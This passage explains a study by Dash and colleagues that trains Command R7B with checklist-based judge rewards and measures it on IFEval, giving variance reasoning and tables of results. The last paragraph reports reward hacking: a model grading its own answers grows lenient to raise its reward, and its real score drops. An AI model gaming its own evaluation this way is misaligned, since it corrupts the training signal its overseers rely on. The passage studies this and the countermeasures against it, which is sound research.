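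Splitting the verdict into several yes-or-no questions makes the reward less noisy. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 0.25. The average of $K$ verdicts with independent errors has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$, or about 0.04 for six questions. Most of the checklists had between five and eight questions. Real errors are probably correlated, which makes the benefit smaller. The drawback of splitting is that an answer that breaks one rule in six still earns partial credit of 0.83.

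To measure how well this works, they chose requests whose requirements a program *can* check. They trained Command R7B, a model from the company Cohere, on the judge's verdicts and used the exact rules only for evaluation, on a benchmark called IFEval. It scored 73.9% before training. The table gives its score after 200 steps of GRPO, with two different judges:

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
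|---|---|---|
| Command R7B itself | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The dataset's own list of requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Training on the exact rules, a perfect reward, gave 87.2%. Training with a perfect checklist and an imperfect judge came within one or two points of that, and most of the remaining shortfall came from the checklists. With the weaker judge, a better checklist raised the score by more than 7 points. In longer runs of 500 steps, the model reached 84.2% and 85.0% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 88.9% with the rules.

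They also compared the checklist with a single verdict on the whole answer. The checklist scored higher with the smaller judge (84.2% to 80.8%) and slightly lower with the larger one (85.0% to 85.6%). Measured against the rules, the smaller judge's single verdicts accepted only 48% of the correct answers and rejected 66% of the incorrect ones. This makes $J$, the signal strength defined earlier for checkers, 0.14, compared with 0.59 for separate questions. Some of this difference comes from the rules themselves, which ignore content. If a prompt asks for two science fiction books, a judge might reject *1984* as political fiction, while the rule only counts the items in the list.

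No people judged these outputs either, and the experiment covers unusually clear-cut requirements. Dash and colleagues mention an earlier method for less clear-cut tasks, *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal and colleagues, in which an outside judge also scores answers against written criteria. They describe it as also relying on reference answers, unlike their own checklists.

Letting the policy judge its own answers would take less compute than using a separate judge, but the policy can raise its reward by judging more leniently. When Dash and colleagues tried this without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They then also trained the model on labelled verdicts, took several votes on each question and penalised "yes" votes on answers that had failed. This version's score rose to 77.0% in 100 steps, still well below the result with a separate judge.
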